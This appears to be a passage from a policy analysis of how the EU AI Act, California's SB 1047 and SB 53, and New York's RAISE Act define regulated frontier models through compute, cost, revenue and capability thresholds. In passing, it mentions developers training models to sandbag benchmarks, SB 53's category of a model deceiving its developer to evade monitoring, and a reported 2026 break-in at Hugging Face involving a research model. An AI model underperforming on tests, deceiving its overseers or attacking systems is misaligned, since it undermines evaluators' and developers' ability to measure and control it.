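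Alternatively, the developer may concede that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission has ruled out the most obvious evidence for this, the developer's own safeguards. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the developer must keep assessing and mitigating them. The guidelines give no example of an argument of this kind that would succeed.

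The duties continue while the Commission considers either argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission sends the developer a draft decision and lets it respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so the developer of an unremarkable model could be subject to the full duties for some time.

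The procedure deals poorly with models that newer ones have overtaken. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and Article 52 lets the developer request a reassessment later only if the Commission itself designated the model. Any other developer could reason that its overtaken model no longer meets Article 51(1)(a) and has therefore left the class automatically. The Commission's FAQ supports this reasoning by saying that membership may change over time, but the developer would act on that reasoning at its own risk.

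### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also bring a model into the class itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It may do so because a developer failed to notify it, in which case it can also impose a fine. Or it may find that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to the high-impact kind. For that finding it has to take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, summarised here from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*:

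- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by estimates of cost, time or energy use;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, including specific types such as biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
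- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the law presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not say how to weigh these criteria, so designation is a standard, with one small numerical rule inside it. The Commission can classify a mediocre model that a great many businesses rely on. Dangerousness is not a separate criterion, so a dangerous ability counts only if it qualifies as a capability under (e) or shows up in the type of output under (d).

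Qureshi and colleagues point out that the protein model ESM3 works with biological sequences, but this criterion doesn't apply if ESM3 is too specialised to count as general-purpose.

A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

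Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's web pages for Articles 51 and 52 link to its guidelines but not to such a list. They also name no designated or exempted models, though some may exist. Even a complete list would not identify the exempted models, because it would omit both them and models whose developers had never notified the Commission.

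### Whether capability is enough

Lawyers can read Article 51(1)(a) in two ways. On the more literal reading, high-impact capabilities are sufficient for classification:

1. A general-purpose model "shall be classified" as a systemic-risk model if it meets "any of the following conditions".
2. Condition (a) requires only high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines without mentioning harm.
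3. A model with those capabilities therefore belongs to the class, and nobody has to show that it presents a systemic risk.

The recitals support this reading. Under recital 111, a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities", or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market. Article 51(2) presumes only that a model over the threshold has high-impact capabilities, but recital 112, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, presumes that it is a systemic-risk model. The Commission also writes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities determine whether a model belongs to the class, and that the duties begin as soon as the model meets the condition.

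Hacker and colleagues reject this reading. They argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient:

1. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately, and requires a significant impact and the potential to spread at scale as well as a link to high-impact capabilities.
2. If capabilities were sufficient, the class would include a leading model that presents no systemic risk, for instance because its guardrails are nearly perfect.
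3. The purpose of the rules is to control systemic risk, so they should not cover such a model. (This premise is implicit in what they call a purposive analysis.)
4. A model must therefore have high-impact capabilities and also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it.

Article 52(2) is probably the best textual evidence for their side. It lets a developer argue that its model presents no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", meaning the capability condition. This argument would be pointless if capabilities alone determined systemic risk. But the paragraph allows it only "exceptionally" and requires the developer to prove it. If the developer fails, the model counts as a systemic-risk model under Article 52(3), again without anyone having to show that the risk exists.

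Together, these provisions fit a position between the two readings, close to the one in the Commission's guidelines. A model with high-impact capabilities is in the class unless and until it is proven to present no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues are right that capabilities alone do not settle the classification, but the text gives little support to the idea that the Commission must first establish a risk. Their guardrails example also fails under the Commission's interpretation, which excludes arguments from safeguards, although the Court of Justice could disagree. In practice the dispute is about who has to prove what, which matters a great deal when evidence is thin, as it usually is before a model's training has finished.

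The word "specific" in Article 3(65) is also ambiguous, and Hacker and colleagues distinguish three meanings. On the first, only kinds of risk unique to the most advanced models count, which excludes nearly everything because older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation. On the second, a familiar risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly greater. On the third and loosest, a risk counts if it comes from any ability that advanced models have, even one that weaker models share. They would prefer the third but conclude that the second fits the Act best, partly because recital 110 describes systemic risks as growing with capability.

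Under the second meaning, a risk that old and new models present equally is not systemic, however grave it is. Hacker and colleagues mention image models well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures of real people. They propose that lawmakers define systemic risk by its harm alone and separately choose which models to regulate, by compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. A threshold chosen openly for convenience would be easier to defend than one that has to indicate risk.

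### Scoring capability from benchmarks

Article 51(1)(a) calls for technical tools to evaluate capabilities. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and comparing it with the number for a reference model that the regulator has chosen. The study is in the same Joint Research Centre collection as Burden and colleagues' work on generality.

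The method builds on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which found that a model's results on many tests mostly reflect a few underlying capabilities. According to the summary in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), capabilities estimated this way from 77 models predicted performance on new tasks better than training compute or parameter counts did.

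The statistical technique is principal component analysis, which takes a table of models' scores and finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at programming and science, this combination, called the first principal component, is a reasonable measure of general capability.

For their worked example, Hobbhahn and colleagues used 33 models and four benchmarks:

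- MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning;
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour;
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, a programming test.

They put the four sets of scores on a common scale and calculated the first component, which accounted for 69 percent of the variation. With scores expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, the formula is

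Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests, which gives a combined score of about 0.98, or 0.99 before they rounded the weights. They took GPT-4o as the reference model, so any model scoring at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities. Nine of the 33 models did, including GPT-4o. They called this choice of reference arbitrary, and wrote that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. With o1-preview as the reference, only two of the 33 would have qualified.

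To avoid running every test on weak models, Hobbhahn and colleagues would start with MMLU-Pro and stop if a model scored below 65 percent. Models that passed would take the science and mathematics tests next. Only those that did well enough on these would take the rest, which in the full proposal include two expensive tests of how well a model works as an agent.

The ranking stayed fairly stable when they removed benchmarks or models. They compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.91 to 0.93 after dropping any one benchmark, 0.80 to 0.88 when keeping only two, and 0.98 on average after removing 20 of the 33 models at random.

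A stable ranking can still be wrong if the scores behind it are bad. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came third from bottom because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain this case and warn that there may be others. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, may be one of them. It is listed at 0.733 on the hardest mathematics problems in their results, slightly above o1-preview, but that figure may be one of the few missing entries that they filled in statistically. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept, and a regulator would have to do it far more carefully.

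They also warn that good models eventually reach the ceiling of any benchmark, and they thought this might already have happened with HumanEval, so they recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. They add that a developer might train its model to do badly on the chosen tests, although low public scores would hurt its reputation with customers. They leave open whether their method is a suitable tool for Article 51(1)(a) at all.

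Even so, the method fits the definition in Article 3(64) better than compute does, because it compares models with one another and its reference point can be updated as they improve. Between updates, it also gives developers a number they can check. But like the tests of generality, it can be applied only once a model exists.

### Two models on the wrong side of the line

Two of the 33 models show that the 10^25 presumption and the capability standard can give opposite results. At six operations per parameter per token, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, passes 10^25 FLOP after training on about 4 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, passes it only after about 23 trillion. Unless Meta used remarkably little data or Alibaba remarkably much, the presumption covers Llama and misses Qwen. But Qwen's benchmark score was 1.11, above the GPT-4o threshold, while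 Llama's was 0.52, well below it.

Like Llama, Heron is above 10^25 FLOP but behind its rivals. Its developer has a good case for exemption because Heron's benchmark results are mediocre and its compute is only just over the threshold. But Heron will also guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and recital 110 lists lower barriers to weapons development as an example of systemic risk. The developer's argument still stands, because the Commission reasons that only models with high-impact capabilities present systemic risks. To keep Heron in the class, the Commission would have to designate it, perhaps relying on evaluations of its chemistry capabilities or on the number of businesses using it.

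Suppose that another developer matches the best models in the world with 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Its model has high-impact capabilities, so it meets Article 51(1)(a) directly and the duties apply at once. Article 52(1) refers to the capability condition itself, so it appears to require the developer to notify the Commission. In its guidelines, however, the Commission ties notification to the presumption, which for a developer training its own model currently means crossing the compute threshold. On the Commission's interpretation, this developer could have all the duties of a systemic-risk provider without having to tell the Commission that its model exists.

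## Covered model: the compute and cost test in California's SB 1047

The EU kept a capability standard and presumed that models above a compute threshold met it. California's SB 1047 originally defined covered models by a compute threshold and a capability clause, but the version the legislature passed in August 2024 used only compute and cost thresholds. The main threshold, 10^26 operations, came from a federal executive order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month after it passed, partly because of how it chose the models to regulate.

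### A federal stopgap

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies to tell the federal government about their work on "dual-use foundation models", including how they protected the models and what their safety tests had found. The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines such a model as one that:

- is "trained on broad data", generally with self-supervision;
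- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

The examples of dangerous tasks closely resemble those of Anderljung and colleagues: helping non-experts make weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

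A company could not reliably apply this definition to a model it had not yet trained. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary set them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". (Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers.) This interim rule brought the figure of 10^26 into American policy. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

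The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because it was meant for a different kind of model. It probably covered the largest version of the protein model ESM3, but not the smallest. The EU's guidelines seem to leave ESM3 out.

Senator Scott Wiener used the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's AI executive order in SB 1047, but not the order's separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump later revoked the order, in January 2025.

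### The capability clause

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024. Four of them show how the definition of a "covered model" changed.

| Version | Compute test | Further condition or alternative | Modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 "in 2024" | Or similar benchmark performance or general capability | Always derivatives |
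| 16 April | Over 10^26 | Or enough compute to expect the performance of a 10^26 model of 2024 | Always derivatives |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 | And over $100 million | Not derivatives if fine-tuned with over 25% of the original compute |
| Final | Over 10^26 | And over $100 million | Covered models if fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25, costing over $10 million |

The first version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was the broadest. A model that fell short on a particular benchmark could still qualify if it was "of otherwise similar general capability". The words "in 2024" in the compute test were a bigger problem because, read literally, they limited the test to models trained that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, explains in a footnote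 that the drafters had meant to remove them.

The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) uses "in 2024" only in the capability clause, where the date sets the standard for comparison. The clause covered a model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform at least as well, on common benchmarks of general performance, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the clause responded to worries that more efficient training would soon make the compute figure inadequate.

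Unlike the EU's standard for high-impact capabilities, which rises as the best models improve, this level of performance would have stayed at its 2024 level, while the compute needed to reach it would have fallen. If better methods had halved that compute every year, then after about three years a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the amount used for the imaginary model Heron, could have met the clause.

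But developers would have had trouble applying it. Wiener told the committee that the largest models were believed to have used only about 10^25 operations. If so, a developer would have had to compare the benchmark performance of a model it had not yet trained with that of a 10^26-operation model that did not exist. The committee thought the definition was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used. The February text had at least referred to industry practice and standard-setting organisations.

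A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice and predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. Wiener could not easily satisfy both complaints, because the clause that made the definition uncertain also protected it against becoming obsolete. The June text dropped the clause, so a model that matched the 2024 benchmark level with 4 × 10^25 operations would have been covered in April but not in June.

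The early versions also let a developer exempt a model by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a "hazardous capability", such as enabling a chemical attack with mass casualties. One way to qualify was to show that the model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than an uncovered model that "manifestly" lacked such capabilities. This resembled the EU's procedure for rebutting the presumption, except that the developer made the decision itself and could make it before training.

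The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed removing this exemption in June, and the final bill does not include it. After the removal, a model's danger affected its developer's duties but not whether the model was covered. The developer of a harmless model over both thresholds would still have needed a safety protocol and annual audits.

### A hundred million dollars

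The California Legislature's June text added the cost condition. At first this changed little, since $100 million was roughly what 10^26 operations cost, according to Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm. But the two conditions would have separated as computing became cheaper. If p is the market price of one operation, a model was covered only if its training compute exceeded

the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ p)

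At the mid-2024 price of about one dollar per 10^18 operations, $100 million bought 10^26 operations, the same as the bill's compute threshold. If the price halved, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations, and a developer could train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $75 million without being covered. The cost condition would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold as chips improved, and an annual inflation adjustment from 2026 would have raised it a little more. The abandoned capability clause would have lowered the threshold as training methods improved.

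The Assembly committee wrote that the legislature might have to change the dollar figure if models trained with 10^26 operations became cheaper and proved broadly capable of causing critical harms. Under the final bill, a state agency could reset the compute figures starting in 2027, but not the dollar amounts.

The cost condition was attractive because small companies could understand it. A start-up might not know how many operations its training run would take, but it would know whether it had $100 million to spend on computing. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on a campaign website for the bill, told most start-ups and all companies building applications that they would have few or no new duties. The Assembly committee made the same point in response to claims that the bill was onerous.

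The final text, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also removed some possible disputes about cost. It used average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A company with its own chips therefore could not avoid coverage by citing its lower costs, and later price changes could not affect whether a model met the threshold. The developer estimated the cost, but the estimate had to be reasonable. Apart from arguments over which operations to count, a developer could work out in advance whether its model was covered.

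### Modified copies

A downstream modifier is someone who alters a model that another party trained. The early texts called any modified copy a "derivative model", however much training the modifier had added, and placed the main duties on the developer of the original. The 5 June text changed this for anyone who used more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. Developers often keep that figure secret, so a modifier might not know whether they had crossed the threshold. A fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which was easier to check, later replaced the percentage.

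It was also extremely high for fine-tuning. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters, the usual formula gives

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^5) = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

which is 25 million times below the threshold. The original developer would have remained responsible for guarding against the effects of nearly all fine-tuning, and the committee doubted that this was possible.

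The final bill also contained an apparent drafting mistake. It made a fine-tuned model a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. But its definition of a "covered model derivative" applied the $10 million condition to smaller amounts of fine-tuning too. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $10,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative. At mid-2024 prices, $10 million bought about 10^25 operations, so the only fine-tuned copies that counted as derivatives were those fine-tuned with roughly 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 operations.

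The June committee version had no such condition. A court might have read the final one generously, and other provisions would have reduced the problem. Developers would have had to consider modifications after training, expressly including fine-tuning, when testing their models, and harm done with a cheap copy might still have counted as harm that the original model "materially enabled". Even so, the condition shows that a precise number can create a gap if drafters put it in the wrong place.

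### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need rules of its own. The argument against this bill runs roughly as follows:

1. SB 1047 selects models by their cost and the amount of computation used to develop them.
2. Smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it selects.
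3. Risk also depends on use, but the bill does not consider whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.
4. The bill would therefore miss some dangerous models, giving the public a "false sense of security", while imposing strict requirements on large systems doing basic tasks.
5. Regulation should follow evidence about AI systems and their capabilities, and keep pace with the technology.
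6. California should therefore look for a different framework.

The first premise is true of the final bill's definition but not of its duties. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That understates the audits, the shutdown capability and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, but these duties still concerned catastrophes rather than every basic task.

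The third premise is weak for some of those catastrophes and stronger for others. Heron's ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent is just as dangerous if its developer sells the model as a homework tutor. But the bill also covered serious harm from models acting with little human supervision, and that harm depends heavily on the setting. A model controlling part of an electricity grid can do damage that it could not do summarising letters.

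In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. Wiener had given the best reply to the objection about size that spring, when he defended 10^26 as the point at which developers should begin testing. He argued that the next generation of models would be larger than any before it and that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities without tests. Under this argument, the threshold does not certify that smaller models are safe. Newsom wanted to evaluate a system's "actual risks" regardless of its size, but a law still needs a way to determine whose models need evaluating, a circularity that Anderljung and colleagues had also faced in 2023.

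Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model, but the second premise is plausible, and the federal order had already made some allowance for it by setting a compute threshold of 10^23 for biological models. The legislature could have copied that threshold into SB 1047 to address specialised models with little loss of certainty, although developers might have argued over what "primarily" biological data meant. The capability clause would have helped with efficient general models, but with a greater loss of certainty. Restoring the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities would have reduced the burden on harmless large ones.

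The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on 10^26 operations and $100 million alone. To reject thresholds altogether, Newsom would have needed to show that regulating only the largest models is worse than regulating none. It might be worse if the bill created a "false sense of security" and the public or the legislature relaxed after it became law, but the veto message contains no evidence that they would. Newsom did ask for a firmer empirical basis, and he commissioned an expert report after the veto.

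Heron is a harder case than ESM3, because none of these repairs would reliably cover it. It is a general model, so a biological threshold does not apply. It was trained with about an eighth of the compute that SB 1047 required for coverage, and its mediocre benchmark scores might keep it outside a capability clause too. Only a test of its chemistry capabilities would reveal the danger, and under the final bill its developer had no duty to run one.

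## Frontier model and large frontier developer: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom turned to experts who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025. The report takes no position on any bill, but one chapter addresses a problem Newsom had raised, which is how a law should choose which developers to regulate. California enacted SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047, that September. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December and rewrote it three months later to match California's law.

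### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure, and find a precedent for each kind in other American or European law:

- Developer-level thresholds measure the company, for instance by its headcount. American workplace-safety rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records.
- Cost-level thresholds measure what went into the model, in money or computation. Their precedent is the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for plants that could emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants.
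- Model-level thresholds measure the finished model, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws. The limit on lead in children's products works like this.
- Impact-level thresholds measure use. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

By default, they advise lawmakers to pick the measure that fits the law's purpose. Lawmakers who want to spare start-ups can exempt companies by headcount or revenue, and those worried about misuse should look at tests of the abilities people might misuse.

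Three practical criteria can support the opposite choice. The first is how early the quantity can be known. Compute does better on this than test results, and user numbers do worst. The second is whether people agree on how to measure the quantity, and the third is whether outsiders can check it. An earlier New York AI rule let companies decide whether it applied to them, and it seems to have had little effect as a result.

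Training compute does well on the first criterion and fairly well on the other two, but Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not use it alone. Different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, better methods keep making the figures out of date, and compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. They added that, more recently, developers were shifting computation from training to inference (running the finished model), and distillation (training a model on a more capable one's outputs) was making compute harder to account for. If lawmakers used compute at all, it would probably work best as a first filter that is easy to apply, as Heim and Koessler had also recommended.

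They also judged generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build a very influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small by headcount, while a large company from another industry might be covered just for trying out AI. They preferred thresholds based on risk evaluations or actual use, but there was no agreement on which evaluations to trust, and the developer of an openly released model may not know who is using it.

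### The nested definitions

The law that followed relies on compute and company revenue, the two measures the report had warned about. The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) build on one another:

- A foundation model is an AI model that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".
- A frontier model is a foundation model whose developer used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train it. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.
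- A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used, or intends to use, at least that much computing power to train it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The first definition is close to Stanford's 2021 definition and the European Parliament's 2023 one. The word "designed" makes the developer's intention matter again, after the EU's negotiators had dropped it. A weather model trained with 10^27 operations is not a frontier model, because its developer did not design it for general output.

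Since later training counts, a model can become a frontier model after its release. A developer might use 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run, release the model, and then pass the threshold by adding 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good outputs. A developer can become a frontier developer much earlier, on the day it starts a run it intends to take past the threshold.

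The revenue in the last definition can come from any line of business. It includes the revenue of every company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. A supermarket chain with enough grocery sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model.

None of these definitions mentions danger or compares one model with another, so "frontier model" in SB 53 differs from both meanings in use in 2023. It also differs from the expert report's use of the term for the most capable foundation models. The report's examples, from March 2025, include Alibaba's QwQ-32B. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 32 billion parameters would need more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, so QwQ-32B is almost certainly not a frontier model under California law.

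The act addresses danger in the duties it imposes, most of which concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The act does not cover the imaginary model Heron, which helps with nerve agents, because Heron is well below the compute threshold. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

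### Who has to do what

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report on releasing a model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement |
| Published safety framework | Not required | Required, and the developer must follow it |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
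| Risk from internal use | No regular reporting | Summaries to the state, every three months by default |
| Misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk | Also banned on compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty in the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row matters most. Every frontier developer has to report a critical safety incident, but the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalty only from a large one, above the $500 million line. Below that line, the state has to trust developers to comply, although employees who suffer retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size, and other California laws might help in some cases.

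SB 53 deals with internal models more directly than the EU's AI Act does. A company can be a frontier developer without selling anything or letting anyone outside the company use its model. The release report is required only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party, so a purely internal model never needs one. But a large frontier developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The state keeps summaries of the developer's assessments confidential.

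The research model that helped break into Hugging Face in July 2026 is therefore an easier case in California than in Europe. If OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations, it was a frontier model although only a few employees had used it. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to California is less clear, because a "critical safety incident" covers only four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
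- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The incident is harder to classify than the model. Unless the break-in injured someone or did damage on a catastrophic scale, only the fourth could apply, and that depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI itself.

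### From $100 million to $500 million

SB 53 had no revenue test in early July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a single class of "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with one such model also had duties for its smaller foundation models, although it could exclude those that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how it did so.

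At that hearing the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists an amendment the next day and two more on 2 and 5 September. By then, according to the committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the revenue threshold was $500 million, developers below it had lighter duties, and the bill no longer covered models below the compute threshold. The committee presents these changes as a response to the bill's opponents and does not explain the choice of $500 million.

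The effect on a company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations depended on its revenue:

| Annual revenue | Text of 8 July | With the $100 million test | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | None | Lighter duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $1 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The September changes clearly eased the burden on a company earning $300 million, but they restored some duties for the smallest companies, which the July amendment had exempted entirely. The full duties also shrank. The final act does not require independent audits. The July text had required large developers to publish their assessments of internal-use risks, while the final act has them send the state confidential summaries instead.

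### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, before California settled on a revenue test. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers agree to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

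The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version signed in December, defines a frontier model in two ways. Under the first, the developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Under the second, a developer produced it by "knowledge distillation" from a model of the first kind, at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The act's duties apply to a "large developer", meaning one that has trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

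| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Foundation model | Any AI model | Foundation model |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Over 10^26 |
| Compute cost of the model | No test | Over $100 million, or over $5 million if distilled | No test |
| Test for the full duties | Over $500 million revenue | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $500 million revenue |
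| Developer's own use | Not deployment | Deployment, with exceptions | Not deployment |
| University research | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt in New York State |

The first test closely resembles the one in SB 1047. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, expected the test to depend on whether a developer had spent $100 million. The distillation clause was new. It addresses a weakness of compute thresholds, since a distilled model can inherit much of a larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation.

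The distillation clause would have covered less than it seems to. The act defines knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could argue that its model was not similar enough, or not smaller. A model distilled from another distilled model was not covered, because the original had to be a frontier model of the first kind. Most importantly, a company that spent $8 million distilling someone else's model had made a frontier model, but it was not a large developer and had no duties unless its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million. In practice, the clause mostly covered the smaller models that leading laboratories make from their own large ones.

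The New York State Senate (2026) text repeals all of this and adopts California's definitions almost word for word. It drops the distillation clause and both cost tests. Without the $100 million test, the law reaches more developers as computing gets cheaper, because one that spends only $60 million to pass 10^26 operations is now a frontier developer. The law also covers fewer distilled models, since one now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations or if some of the larger model's compute legally counts as its own.

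The amendments also removed a less noticed provision in the December version, under which a developer that sold all its rights in a frontier model passed its responsibilities to the buyer. The new definition covers only those who have trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so a company that buys a model from a bankrupt laboratory and runs it unchanged does not appear to be covered in either state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers. That exclusion makes sense for a customer of ChatGPT, but less sense for a company that has bought the underlying model.

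The change in the meaning of "deploy" weakened the act more. The December version barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deploying included the developer's own use, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. The amended act has no such ban and handles internal use as California does, through the framework and regular summaries. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

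New York's law still differs from California's in some respects. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having grounds to believe, that one has occurred. It expressly covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the law has no whistleblower protections.

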